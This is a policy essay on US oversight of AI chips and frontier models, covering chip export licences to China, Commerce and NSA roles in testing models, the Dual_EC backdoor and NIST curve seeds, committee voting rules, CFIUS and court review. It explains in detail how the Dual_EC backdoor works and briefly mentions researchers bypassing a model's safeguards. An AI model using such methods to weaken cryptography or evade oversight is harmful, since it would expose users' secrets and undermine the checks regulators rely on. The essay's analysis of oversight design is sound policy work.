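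In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published details of the licences in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). It is unclear how many of the chips arrived.

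Tencent and Alibaba are both on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that some buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licences, so a buyer's presence on the list doesn't prove that Commerce overrode Defense. The totals also don't show whether Defense objected and lost, agreed to the sales, or let its 30 days run out.

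In the H200 case, Trump decided first and left the departments to argue about conditions. The president is supposed to decide last, after three levels of officials have argued about a particular sale. State could still win tougher terms, but an official who thought that no H200 should go to China had nobody left to appeal to. Although Trump was entitled to set the policy, he did so before the formal review could give him the departments' written reasons for and against each sale.

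Many legislators wanted a firmer rule. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would make Commerce require licences for certain chips, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026). McGuire now expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of the year. The act would write the limits on sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months.

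On November 16, Commerce also tightened the rules in response to the Megaspeed scandal. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called this the first policy response to the scandal. McGuire explains that exporters now need a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and that Chinese companies may no longer rent large numbers of the chips they can't buy. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that no further restrictions were necessary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). He had been stricter than Commerce about Megaspeed, so Commerce is probably not the only department that cares about sales.

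### Commerce as an overseer of AI models

Commerce already has some power over models, and in June 2026 it placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. It also houses CAISI, the civilian testing centre. If Congress wanted one department to license frontier models, Commerce would be an obvious candidate.

Staffing would be an immediate problem. The 2025 backlog held up chips that companies had already designed and tested. A similar backlog in model licensing would delay nearly every major release, and officials would face heavy pressure to approve models without careful review. CAISI is too small to make up the staff shortage.

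Commerce would also depend on other agencies for intelligence on foreign threats. BIS considers available intelligence when it reviews an application, but other agencies collect most of it. In April 2026 two House committees held a classified briefing on how export controls were affecting competition with China. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) listed the CIA, the NSA and the State and Energy Departments as the briefers and did not mention Commerce. One briefing proves little, but the omission is odd because Commerce runs the controls.

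Commerce's enforcement relies heavily on the companies it regulates. McGuire sees the Megaspeed affair as a warning about this reliance, because investigators still have to work with Nvidia and its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centres. Copied model weights would be harder to trace than chips, because they have no serial numbers or shipping records.

The appeals procedure is worth copying, though it would need to be much faster. The Operating Committee's chair might not rule until day 53, and the president might not receive the case until day 90, but the review in Executive Order 14409 lasts at most 30 days. Officials could save time by skipping the assistant secretaries and sending serious disputes straight to the heads of departments. They should keep the rules that a department that misses its deadline is treated as having no objection and that objections need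 written reasons.

The Entity List's voting rule would suit models less well. If lifting the June controls on Fable had required a unanimous vote, one department could have kept the model off the market for months after the others were satisfied it was safe. A better rule would let a majority restrict a model for a short period, with the restriction lapsing unless a majority voted to renew it.

Any member should also be able to force a vote by a fixed date. Otherwise Commerce, as chair, could leave a dangerous model off the agenda while its developer went on selling it.

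## How classified knowledge reaches a civilian regulator

Supporters of the seven designs disagree first about classified information. If civilian officials can't check what a security agency tells them, the agency is in effect making their decisions. Outsiders can't judge those decisions if officials can check the information but aren't allowed to discuss it.

### Five channels

A regulator gets the fullest access when its own staff hold clearances. A cleared scientist at CAISSI, the civilian testing centre, could read an NSA report on foreign hackers, ask how the NSA knows, and compare the report with her own tests. But the NSA may decide she doesn't need to know a particular fact, and she may not realise anything is missing. She also can't explain to an uncleared director why she changed her mind, so the people who make decisions need clearances too.

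Clearances don't make up for a shortage of experts. The civilian cybersecurity agency CISA had a formal role in building the NSA's classified benchmark. According to the Brennan Center, the Trump administration had by then cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. After those losses, CISA will find it hard to challenge the NSA, even if its remaining staff can read the classified material.

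An NSA employee on loan to the regulator arrives with a clearance and can answer questions at once. The regulator can test the employee's reasoning but sees only the evidence the employee is willing and allowed to share. The regulator could also lend one of its own engineers to the NSA for a year. The engineer would learn how the NSA builds its tests and bring that knowledge back, and would not depend on the NSA for promotion.

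Secure rooms let cleared civilians read documents or run tests on isolated computers. This is the best way to check a result, because the regulator can repeat the test itself and change the settings to see whether the result holds. But the agency that owns the room controls the timetable, and the developer has to agree to move its model there.

An unclassified summary gives the conclusions and leaves out the sources. The regulator can compare it with public facts and its own tests, but can't see what the writer omitted. A big advantage of a summary is that the company concerned can read it and reply. In June, Anthropic said that the security concerns behind the controls on its models were unspecified, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. If officials were worried only about the method Amazon's researchers had found for bypassing the safeguards,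 they could have described it to Anthropic without exposing any intelligence source.

In the most restrictive channel, the security agency tests a model and tells the regulator only whether it passed or failed. The regulator can't tell whether a model failed because it was dangerous or because the test was faulty. It could still check the agency's testing by submitting models whose abilities it already knows, without saying which is which. If the NSA passed a model that the regulator had deliberately trained to hack, the regulator would know that something was wrong with the testing.

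In March 2026 the civilian centre began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on privacy-preserving evaluations (Collins, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*). Such methods could let a tester put secret questions to a secret model without either side revealing much to the other, though they wouldn't show whether the questions were any good.

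### A random number generator from the NSA

NIST has relied on secret expertise longest in cryptography. It writes encryption standards for the government's unclassified computers, and companies around the world also use these standards. NIST must by law consult other agencies, such as the NSA, about its security standards. The NSA knows a great deal about encryption, but it also breaks codes, so it can benefit from a weakness in a standard that nobody else has noticed.

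In the early 2000s the NSA contributed a random number generator called Dual_EC to an industry standard, and in 2006 NIST included it in its own standard. Computers use these generators to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read most of what the keys protect.

Dual_EC uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. The generator holds a secret number, s. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of the point sQ, then takes the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret number. This is safe if someone picks P and Q at random. But whoever picks the points can create a hidden weakness, called a backdoor, by secretly making P a known multiple of Q, so that P = dQ. An eavesdropper who knows d can reconstruct sQ from the output and multiply it by d to get sP. The eavesdropper then has the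 next secret number and can work out all the later output.

The NSA chose P and Q, the constants in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. According to *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, NIST learned in 2005 that a backdoor was possible. In 2006 researchers also found that the generator's output wasn't properly random. NIST could have fixed this by discarding more of each output, which would also have made the backdoor impractical to use. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

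NIST added a method for generating other points, but it recommended the NSA's points and required them in products that sought government validation. It later explained that the Defense Department was already using Dual_EC and that a backdoor had seemed unlikely. When the security writer Bruce Schneier publicly warned of the danger in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers.

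In September 2013 the press published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. A few days later NIST advised against using Dual_EC, a random number generator in one of its standards, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from a draft of that standard. By then more than 50 validated cryptographic modules included it.

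Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who reviewed the case for NIST, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a backdoor. The evidence is strong but circumstantial. He found no sign that NIST had knowingly allowed one. NIST had no expert on elliptic curves at the time, and its busy staff focused on the parts of the standard they understood.

NIST's staff told the reviewers that they had asked whether there was a backdoor, when they should have asked whether to publish a standard that could have one. They could have answered the second question without secret information. Felten pointed out that NIST could have chosen new points at random in a public ceremony.

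### What the reviewers recommended in 2014

NIST asked seven outside experts for individual reports, which its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology drew on for its recommendations. The committee wanted NIST to hire more cryptographers, involve academics and industry more closely, and hold open competitions for new standards where appropriate. It said NIST could still ask for the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it. The committee also told NIST's managers to seek changes to the consultation requirement wherever it stopped NIST from writing the best standards.

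Vint Cerf of Google, one of the seven, wrote that the NSA must have no veto over NIST. A 1989 agreement between the agencies had come close to giving the NSA one. It required a working group, with half its members chosen by each agency, to review new security techniques before NIST disclosed them. If the agencies couldn't settle an objection within 60 days, either could take it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and NIST could not act until the objection was resolved. The matching passage in the 2010 agreement kept the review but dropped the requirement that NIST wait for a resolution.

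Secrecy also hindered the reviewers. NIST couldn't show the experts its correspondence with the NSA until the NSA cleared it, and nobody from the NSA attended their main meeting. Members of the committee's own cybersecurity panel could see the original documents because they counted as special government employees. Temporary government status is therefore one way to give outsiders access.

In its reply, NIST (2015) put another $6 million into cryptography and related computer security, which is more than half of the AI testing centre's current annual funding. It also promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law clearly prevented it. NIST said it was rewriting its agreement with the NSA and setting up an appeals process for people who thought it had broken its own procedures. Of these sensible changes, only the extra money makes NIST better at spotting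 bad advice.

### Seeds that nobody explained

The NSA also supplied the starting numbers, or seeds, for a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. A computer scrambles each seed in a way that nobody can reverse, then uses the result to define a curve. The NSA therefore couldn't pick a curve and work back to a seed, but it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve it knew how to break. If it knew how to break one curve in a million, it would have needed about a million attempts.

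The NSA provided the seeds for the ECDSA curves "with no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). NIST confirmed that the seeds produced the curves, but couldn't say how many seeds the NSA had tried. The best clue to the seeds' origin was a recollection that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made them from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

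In October 2026, Anthropic's model Claude helped show that the recollection was wrong. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that the NSA had started from a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Filippo Valsorda, a software engineer who had offered a reward for the answer, rewrote the procedure himself to verify it (Valsorda, 2026, *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*).

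This makes a backdoor much less plausible, though someone could still have tried many different clock times. Valsorda also found that the procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the rest are missing. But discarding only half the candidates would be a poor way to find a one-in-a-million curve.

The suspicion had lasted for years, although the explanation revealed no useful secret. The NSA may not have been hiding anything, since the people who passed on the joke story had looked for records and found none. But as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, outsiders had good reason to doubt the agency after Dual_EC. Competitors can also exploit secrecy. In the early 1990s, supporters of RSA, a patented signature method, claimed that the NSA had put a backdoor in a rival method that NIST proposed, according to *A Riddle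 Wrapped in an Enigma*, by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes.

The NSA had also influenced the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which NIST developed in the 1970s.

| What the NSA supplied or urged | What outsiders could tell at the time | What they learned later |
|---|---|---|
| New internal tables for DES | That the tables had changed, but not why | The changes blocked an attack that academics had not yet discovered |
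| A shorter key for DES | That a shorter key is easier to guess | It hastened the end of DES |
| Seeds for the elliptic curves | That the seeds produced the curves, but not where the seeds came from | They came from an ordinary random number generator |
| The points P and Q in Dual_EC | That a backdoor was possible, but not whether there was one | The NSA very probably had one |

The NSA strengthened the DES encryption standard in one way and weakened it in another. A regulator therefore has to decide separately how far to trust each piece of the agency's advice.

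### The halt to the AI centre's reports

On June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that the AI centre had been told to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and the centre was expected to continue testing internally.

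The Journal's unnamed sources linked the pause to fears that people could use advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House didn't publicly confirm that reason. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but neither explained nor denied the pause. In November the White House again didn't answer specific questions about the centre, ABC News reported.

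The reported reason makes some sense, because an attacker can learn from a detailed report which model to use and for what. But the centre's later reports don't fit it very well. In July the centre published *CAISI's Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model that anyone can download. The assessment called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and compared its hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. NIST added that people who run such models themselves can get round the safeguards.

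That information is at least as useful to a hacker as a similar report on a closed American model, whose developer can watch for misuse and cut off access. A report on an unreleased model might reveal something new, whereas anyone could already test GLM-5.2. That would justify delaying a report until the model's release, but not withholding it afterwards.

Rivalry within the government may also have played a part. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the executive order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. It isn't clear how much this mattered, or whether officials also wanted to spare American companies from criticism.

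Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He argued that published findings help outside researchers and testing organisations improve their own work, and asked for publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd). That wording leaves room to withhold dangerous details. Budd also wanted the centre and the NSA to work together, so he was not objecting to the NSA's involvement.

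The government has also kept its testing method from the public. In September the framework for voluntary tests was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Even if the NSA's tests are excellent, outsiders have as little information to judge them by as cryptographers had for the curve seeds.

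### Evidence that would settle the argument

Cryptographers took years to understand the DES tables and more than two decades to explain the seeds. AI regulators can't wait that long, because developers replace their models within months.

The best evidence on whether the NSA's assessments are reliable would come from outsiders with security clearances who checked a random sample of finished assessments each year. They would rerun the tests, look for mistakes and publish how often they reached a different result, without revealing the test questions. The NSA should not choose the sample or employ the checkers. A civilian regulator could reasonably rely on the NSA's pass or fail if the checkers nearly always agreed with it, but would need its own staff present during assessments if the checkers often disagreed.

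The regulator should also keep a record, classified if necessary, of each time it questioned the NSA's advice and what happened next. For Dual_EC, such a record would have shown that NIST gave way after each of two serious warnings. A regulator that never rejects advice may simply be getting good advice, and the outside checks would help show whether the advice is good.

The argument for the pause is easier to test, because the intelligence agencies already watch foreign hackers and could look for any who used the centre's earlier reports to choose a model or plan an attack. A short unclassified summary of even one such case would be a better defence of the pause than anything the White House has said so far.

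## Deadlock, vetoes and unclear responsibility

Supporters of shared power expect several agencies to catch mistakes that a single agency would miss, while critics expect the agencies to stall, or to blame one another when something goes wrong.

The critics are concerned about three failures. Sometimes the agencies make no decision, as when China Mobile USA waited almost eight years for a decision on its licence application. Sometimes one agency blocks what all the others want, as any department can when the rest vote to remove a foreign company from the Entity List. Sometimes the government acts but nobody can tell whose decision it was. If the hacking test that Executive Order 14409 assigned jointly to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA turns out to be poor, each agency can blame the other two.

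### Nine votes and two kinds of mistake

A committee that requires unanimity can block many harmless AI models even if each member rarely makes a mistake. Suppose each of n members has a probability e of wrongly objecting to a harmless model, and their mistakes are independent. They all approve the model with probability (1 − e)^n, so the committee blocks it with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. With nine members, as in CFIUS, and an e of 5 percent, the committee would block 37 percent of harmless models.

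Under majority rule, at least five of the nine have to make the same mistake. The chance that exactly k members do so is C(9,k) × e^k × (1 − e)^(9 − k), where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k members from nine. Adding this up for k from five to nine gives about 1 in 30,000.

Majority rule looks much worse when the model is dangerous. If the danger is hard to see and each of the nine members has a 40 percent chance of missing it, the model gets through about once in 3,800 cases under unanimity, because all nine must miss the danger, but more than a quarter of the time under majority rule, because only five must miss it.

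| Objections needed to block a model | Harmless model blocked | Dangerous model approved |
|---|---|---|
| One (unanimity) | 37% | 0.03% |
| Two | 7% | 0.4% |
| Five (majority rule) | 0.003% | 27% |

Requiring a second objector, as in the middle row, is a possible compromise. It prevents about four-fifths of the wrongful blocks, and dangerous models still rarely get through. But it fails if only one agency can recognise the danger. For example, an NSA analyst who knows that foreign hackers are waiting for a model with a particular ability may never find a second department able to confirm the danger.

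Real officials also don't make their mistakes independently. Suppose the other eight members know little about foreign hackers and copy the NSA's vote. Under any voting rule, the committee then blocks 5 percent of harmless models and approves 40 percent of dangerous ones, just as the NSA would alone. CFIUS members bring their own knowledge, but they all receive the same threat analysis from the Director of National Intelligence, and a mistake in it could mislead them all. A committee gains more from a member with its own evidence, such as a civilian laboratory's test results, than from another department that has read the same analysis.

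In another respect, the arithmetic overstates the risk of deadlock because it treats every objection as final. Members may drop an objection after seeing a colleague's evidence or winning a condition. The law firm Linklaters observes that CFIUS works very hard to reach a consensus. Fewer than 1 in 200 notices filed with CFIUS from 2016 to 2025 ended in a presidential decision. That figure leaves out companies that gave up before that stage, but it is still far below 37 percent.

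### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

The best-known recent failure to agree concerned the sale of U.S. Steel, which is based in Pittsburgh. Japan's Nippon Steel announced in December 2023 that it would buy the company for $14.9 billion. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale, and Democrats and Republicans both badly wanted to win Pennsylvania in the 2024 presidential election.

On March 14, 2024, before the review began, President Biden said it was vital for U.S. Steel to remain American-owned. According to the government, CFIUS received the companies' notice that day and formally accepted it 12 days later. The union endorsed Biden on March 20.

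A review and investigation should last at most 90 days, but the committee then took nine months because the companies twice withdrew their notice and filed it again. In their later lawsuit, *Petition for Review* (2025), U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel complain that the committee did not explain its concerns until August 31, the Saturday of a holiday weekend, and then gave them one business day to reply. The companies met with officials several times that autumn, but they say staff told them in October that political superiors had not authorized staff even to comment on a draft agreement. If the companies' account is accurate, the committee neglected the bargaining that normally settles such disagreements.

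On December 23 the committee told the companies that it could not agree on whether the conditions they had proposed would deal with the risk. CNN reported that the Defense Secretary, the Secretary of State and the Treasury Secretary thought there were not enough grounds to block the deal. The US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, opposed it, and officials at the Energy and Commerce Departments had concerns. The committee was therefore not split between security officials who wanted to block the sale and civilians who wanted to allow it. The law firm Freshfields later warned clients that an objection can come from an agency few people think has a security mission.

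Biden had 15 days to decide and blocked the sale after 11. His order of January 3, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (2025), gave the companies 30 days to abandon the deal. It cited credible evidence that Nippon might threaten national security but did not describe it. In *Statement on the President's Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition* (2025), Biden argued that the country needed a strong, domestically owned steel industry to supply its infrastructure, car makers and defence companies.

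A serious argument for blocking the sale was that a foreign owner might close American mills in a downturn, and a closed mill is hard to reopen in a war. On December 30 the companies offered not to cut capacity at most of their plants for ten years without the committee's approval. Linklaters thought the time limit made the offer less valuable, because the worry was about the industry's long-term survival, and noted that the offer came after the committee had finished its report. But by the companies' account, the committee had acknowledged that the government does not directly buy the kind of steel U.S. Steel makes, which would make the threat indirect at best.

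The committee later moved the deadline for abandoning the deal to June 18 (Narioka, 2025, *U.S. Govt Extends Deadline for Nippon Steel to Abandon U.S. Steel Deal*). This kept the deal open for President Trump, who had also promised to block it but changed his mind after the election. In April he ordered a new review through the White House's *Review of Proposed United States Steel Corporation Acquisition*, which gave the committee 45 days to submit a recommendation stating each agency's position and reasons.

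The committee delivered its recommendation on May 21, a day early. *National security panel split on risks of U.S. Steel deal — again* (Troy, 2025) reported that the members still disagreed, but that a White House official said most of them thought conditions could probably deal with any risks. On June 13 Trump amended Biden's order. His order, also in the Federal Register, kept the finding that the purchase might threaten national security, but allowed the sale if the companies signed a security agreement that the Treasury judged consistent with the government's draft. They signed, and the sale closed on June 18.

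The agreement gave the government a "golden share", which carries special rights without ordinary ownership. The government can appoint one director, and U.S. Steel needs its consent to close or idle a plant, move jobs abroad or cut the promised investment. Levy (2025) reports in *Nippon Steel finalizes $15 billion buyout of U.S. Steel* that Nippon committed to invest $11 billion by 2028.

In both reviews, the committee split, but most members apparently believed that conditions would be enough. One president then banned the sale and the other allowed it. Some of the difference may be due to better terms, since Nippon had greatly increased its promised investment. Trump had also appointed new people to the committee. Still, the president's wishes predict the outcomes better than the committee's analysis does.

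Under majority rule, the committee might have cleared the sale in December 2024. S&P Global reported that Biden had the chance to reject the deal only because the members couldn't agree. However, a president determined to block a sale can put pressure on the officials he has appointed. Majority rule would have made that harder, because he would have needed to win over more of them, but it would not have made the committee independent of him.

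### Why governments divide power anyway

Legal scholars mostly doubt that deadlock can be resolved by putting a single agency in charge. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, argue that overlapping and divided powers are pervasive in American government and that merging agencies will not solve the resulting problems. According to figures cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, a study of joint policymaking, the average law gives powers to almost three executive agencies.

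Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, argues that neither extreme, combining decisions in one agency or splitting them among several, offers a permanent solution. Having the Atomic Energy Commission both promote and regulate reactors, for example, made the conflict between the two roles harder for outsiders to see but did not end it.

*Veto Players* (2002), by the political scientist George Tsebelis, offers a way to predict when shared power will cause deadlock. It defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Adding veto players can make change harder but never easier, and the effect depends on how far apart their views are. A new veto player whose views lie between those of the existing ones makes no difference, because any change that satisfies the players on either side will also satisfy the one in the middle. Giving a veto to a third security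 department with similar views to the other two would therefore cause little extra deadlock, while giving vetoes to both a trade department and a spy agency could cause a great deal.

Tsebelis's theory also shows why the default outcome matters when agencies cannot agree. If the law requires a licence, a deadlock protects the public by keeping a new AI model off the market. Under a voluntary scheme, it protects the developer, who can still release the model.

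One advantage of overlap is that a second agency may notice what the first missed. Suppose CAISI and the NSA each have a 40 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes are independent. If either agency can require a closer look, the chance that a dangerous ability doesn't get one falls to 16 percent. If both have to agree, it rises to 64 percent. Shared power can thus make oversight better or worse than a single agency would, depending on whether each agency can act alone.

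Law professor Jacob Gersen's *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006) argues that legislators can improve agencies' incentives by giving them overlapping jurisdiction, for instance to make them compete. His later article on financial regulation, *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (2014), distinguishes "either-or" enforcement, in which either of two agencies can act, from "mother-may-I" schemes, in which one must first turn to the other. An either-or scheme suits the search for dangers, since the worst result of a false alarm is usually an unnecessary test. It suits a ban less well, because a developer would then have to satisfy two regulators that might want opposite things.

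Two agencies with the same task may each do less if they expect the other to do it, as the political scientist Michael Ting shows in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003). The second agency also needs its own evidence to be a useful check on the first. NIST caught no problems with Dual_EC, a suspect random number generator, because the agency accepted the NSA's assurances about it.

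Agencies can overlap without coordinating. Camacho and Glicksman (2019) warn in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* that legislators do harm when they confuse overlap with coordination. CAISI and the NSA both test models for hacking ability, but no published presidential instruction now requires the NSA to share its results. The government therefore pays for two sets of tests but may not be able to compare the results.

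Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, argues that laws requiring agencies to work together may blur who is accountable and weaken the president's control over them. Freeman and Rossi, by contrast, think strong presidential leadership can make coordination work. The U.S. Steel case does not fit either view well. Presidential control was strong and it was clear who had made the final decision, but the process gave little assurance that the decision was based on the committee's evidence.

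### Remedies

Most of the evidence on remedies for deadlock comes from individual cases, in which several things usually changed at once.

Deadlines help only if nobody can restart the clock, as the nine-month review of U.S. Steel showed. Trump's 45-day limit held, but a president who clearly wants an answer may get one on time even without a written deadline. A deadline can also lead to a worse decision if the agencies wait for most of the period and then rush, as the companies say happened in August 2024.

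**A default outcome** settles what happens if agencies don't decide by the deadline. The export-licensing rule treats a department's silence as no objection, but a department may be silent because it is short of staff. For AI models, a default in favor of release could let the most dangerous models through when testers were busiest, while a default against release would let an agency block a model by doing nothing.

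Freeman and Rossi's list of coordination tools includes a less drastic default, which limits the agency that makes the decision. In American dam licensing, for example, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must normally adopt the conditions that fish and wildlife agencies recommend, and it must publish its reasons if it finds that a condition conflicts with the law. A similar rule could require an AI regulator to follow the NSA's advice unless it gave written reasons for departing from it, with any secrets in a classified annex. The NSA would have more influence than an ordinary adviser but no veto.

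**A single named decision-maker** makes responsibility clear. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. According to TTNews, the White House said it had blocked the plan by threatening to use the golden share, so voters knew whom to credit or blame. But one person with broad powers can also use them for purposes that have little to do with security. Keeping a plant open, for example, is popular whether or not the armed forces need its steel.

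Responsibility for the golden share in US Steel will become less clear after Trump leaves office. Company filings give the power of consent to Trump by name while he is president, and then to the Treasury and Commerce Departments (Associated Press, *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have*, 2025). The White House said that the share belonged to whoever was president, but this contradicts the filings. If both departments must consent, a decision on a future plant closure could stall if they disagree. The companies have not published the full agreement, so outsiders can't check whether it provides for this.

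**Requiring senior officials to sign written objections** discourages careless objections. In the nine-member example, if signing halved each member's wrongful objections, a committee that needed unanimity would block 20 percent of harmless models instead of 37 percent. But a nervous official might also keep quiet about a real danger. If the chance that each member failed to object to a dangerous model rose from 40 to 60 percent, the committee would approve about 1 in 100 such models instead of 1 in 3,800. That increase may be acceptable, but a committee should know about the risk when it requires signatures.

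Trump's memorandum is the closest thing to a test of this remedy. The companies had complained that it wasn't clear whether every member had given Biden its view and reasons in the first review, as they believed the law required. The memorandum required every member to do so in the second. The members still disagreed, but the president had a record of each one's position and reasons. The public learned only the rough balance of opinion, from an anonymous official. An unclassified list of each department's position would have made it much harder for any of them to avoid responsibility.

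**Escalation** is the quickest way out of a deadlock. Biden settled in 11 days what the committee had failed to settle in nine months. But escalation works badly when the president has already promised an answer, because officials who share his view have less reason to bargain and can wait for him to decide. The export-control ladder reduces this problem by putting two committees of senior officials between the first ruling and the president, which gives a dispute two more chances to be settled on its merits.

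## What courts can review

Officials who restrict an AI model on national-security grounds may have to defend the decision in court. American judges have ruled against the government in several security cases, often because officials gave the company no chance to respond. Judges are much less willing to decide whether officials were right about the danger.

### How a court reviews an ordinary regulator

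If a civilian agency refuses a company a licence, the company can ask a court to set the refusal aside under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs most federal agencies. The agency gives the court its record, the documents it had when it decided, and the judge checks the decision against them. The agency has to defend the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers can't rely on new ones in court.

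The agency loses if it broke the law, skipped a required step or acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way, for instance by ignoring an important part of the problem or contradicting its own evidence. The judge doesn't decide whether the refusal was wise. If the agency loses, the judge usually cancels the decision and sends the matter back to the agency, which may reach the same result if it can justify it properly.

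Even in ordinary cases, judges defer somewhat to agencies, giving weight to an agency's judgment instead of forming their own. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges have decided for themselves what an unclear statute means, but they still defer to agencies on technical facts and predictions.

### What a security role changes

Congress has limited review of many security decisions by statute, and the limits vary a great deal.

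| Decision | What a court can do |
|---|---|
| The FCC revokes a telecommunications licence | Review the record and the reasons |
| The president blocks a foreign purchase | Hear constitutional claims, but not review the president's findings |
| The Commerce Department controls an export | Hear constitutional claims, or claims that officials plainly exceeded their powers |
| An agency excludes a technology supplier under a 2018 supply-chain law | Review the exclusion, but only in the D.C. Circuit and only if the company files within 60 days |
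| The NSA labels a model under Executive Order 14409 | Probably nothing, unless the label has legal consequences |

The export-control law of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that lets courts reject arbitrary decisions. Anthropic complained that officials never specified the concern behind the June 2026 controls on its models. That complaint might have succeeded against an ordinary regulator's order, but it would have been a weak argument for challenging an export control.

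Security cases also involve classified evidence, which the government can often show to the judge alone. The company's lawyers then can't point out a mistake in it, and a judge rarely has the technical knowledge to find one unaided. Judges also tend to defer more to officials' predictions about what a hostile state might do.

### Ralls and the Oregon wind farms

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four small companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon. The sites were in or near airspace that the Navy used for training. Ralls told CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment, only after the purchase. The committee restricted Ralls's access to the sites and stopped construction, and in September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the four companies.

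The government didn't show Ralls the evidence behind either order. At the time, officials typically withheld even unclassified reasons, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek*.

Ralls argued that the government had taken its property without due process, the fair procedure that the Fifth Amendment guarantees. The government replied that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision. It also said Ralls had accepted the risk by buying the companies before asking for clearance.

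The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014) rejected both arguments. The court required clear and convincing evidence that Congress had meant to block constitutional claims, and found none. It would not second-guess the president's view of the threat, but it could examine how he had reached it. Ralls had completed its purchase of the wind-farm companies, so it owned them under state law, and its failure to seek clearance first did not remove its right to due process. The government had to tell Ralls what action it was taking, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but did not have to share the classified evidence.

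*Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (Wakeman, 2014) describes the ruling as the first in which a federal court considered what due process requires of the committee. The government then gave Ralls a large amount of unclassified material and claimed executive privilege over only parts of two documents, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. The two sides settled in 2015, so nobody knows whether the company's answers would have changed the president's mind. In 2018 Congress sent future challenges to the D.C. Circuit and provided for judges to read classified evidence privately, but it kept the ban on reviewing the president's findings.

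Ralls's position was unusual because most foreign buyers wait for clearance before buying, so they don't yet own the business when the committee objects. An American AI developer already owns its model, so it could make much the same argument as Ralls if the government banned the model's release.

### When the public evidence is enough

After the FCC revoked the licences of China Telecom's American subsidiary in 2021, the subsidiary argued to the D.C. Circuit that it should have had a live hearing, with witnesses, before a neutral judge. In *China Telecom (Americas) v. FCC* (2022), the court held that an exchange of written arguments was enough. It found the FCC's decision well reasoned and supported by the unclassified evidence, including evidence that the subsidiary had broken promises.

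The FCC had turned advice from security agencies into written reasons that the company could answer and a court could check, so the judges didn't need to rely on secret evidence. This is a considerable advantage over a design in which a security agency decides alone.

The Supreme Court also avoided secret evidence when it ruled on TikTok in January 2025. A 2024 law required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or lose access to the American market. The government had filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not read. All nine justices voted to uphold the law, and the court said it had relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he welcomed this because secret evidence raises serious constitutional problems.

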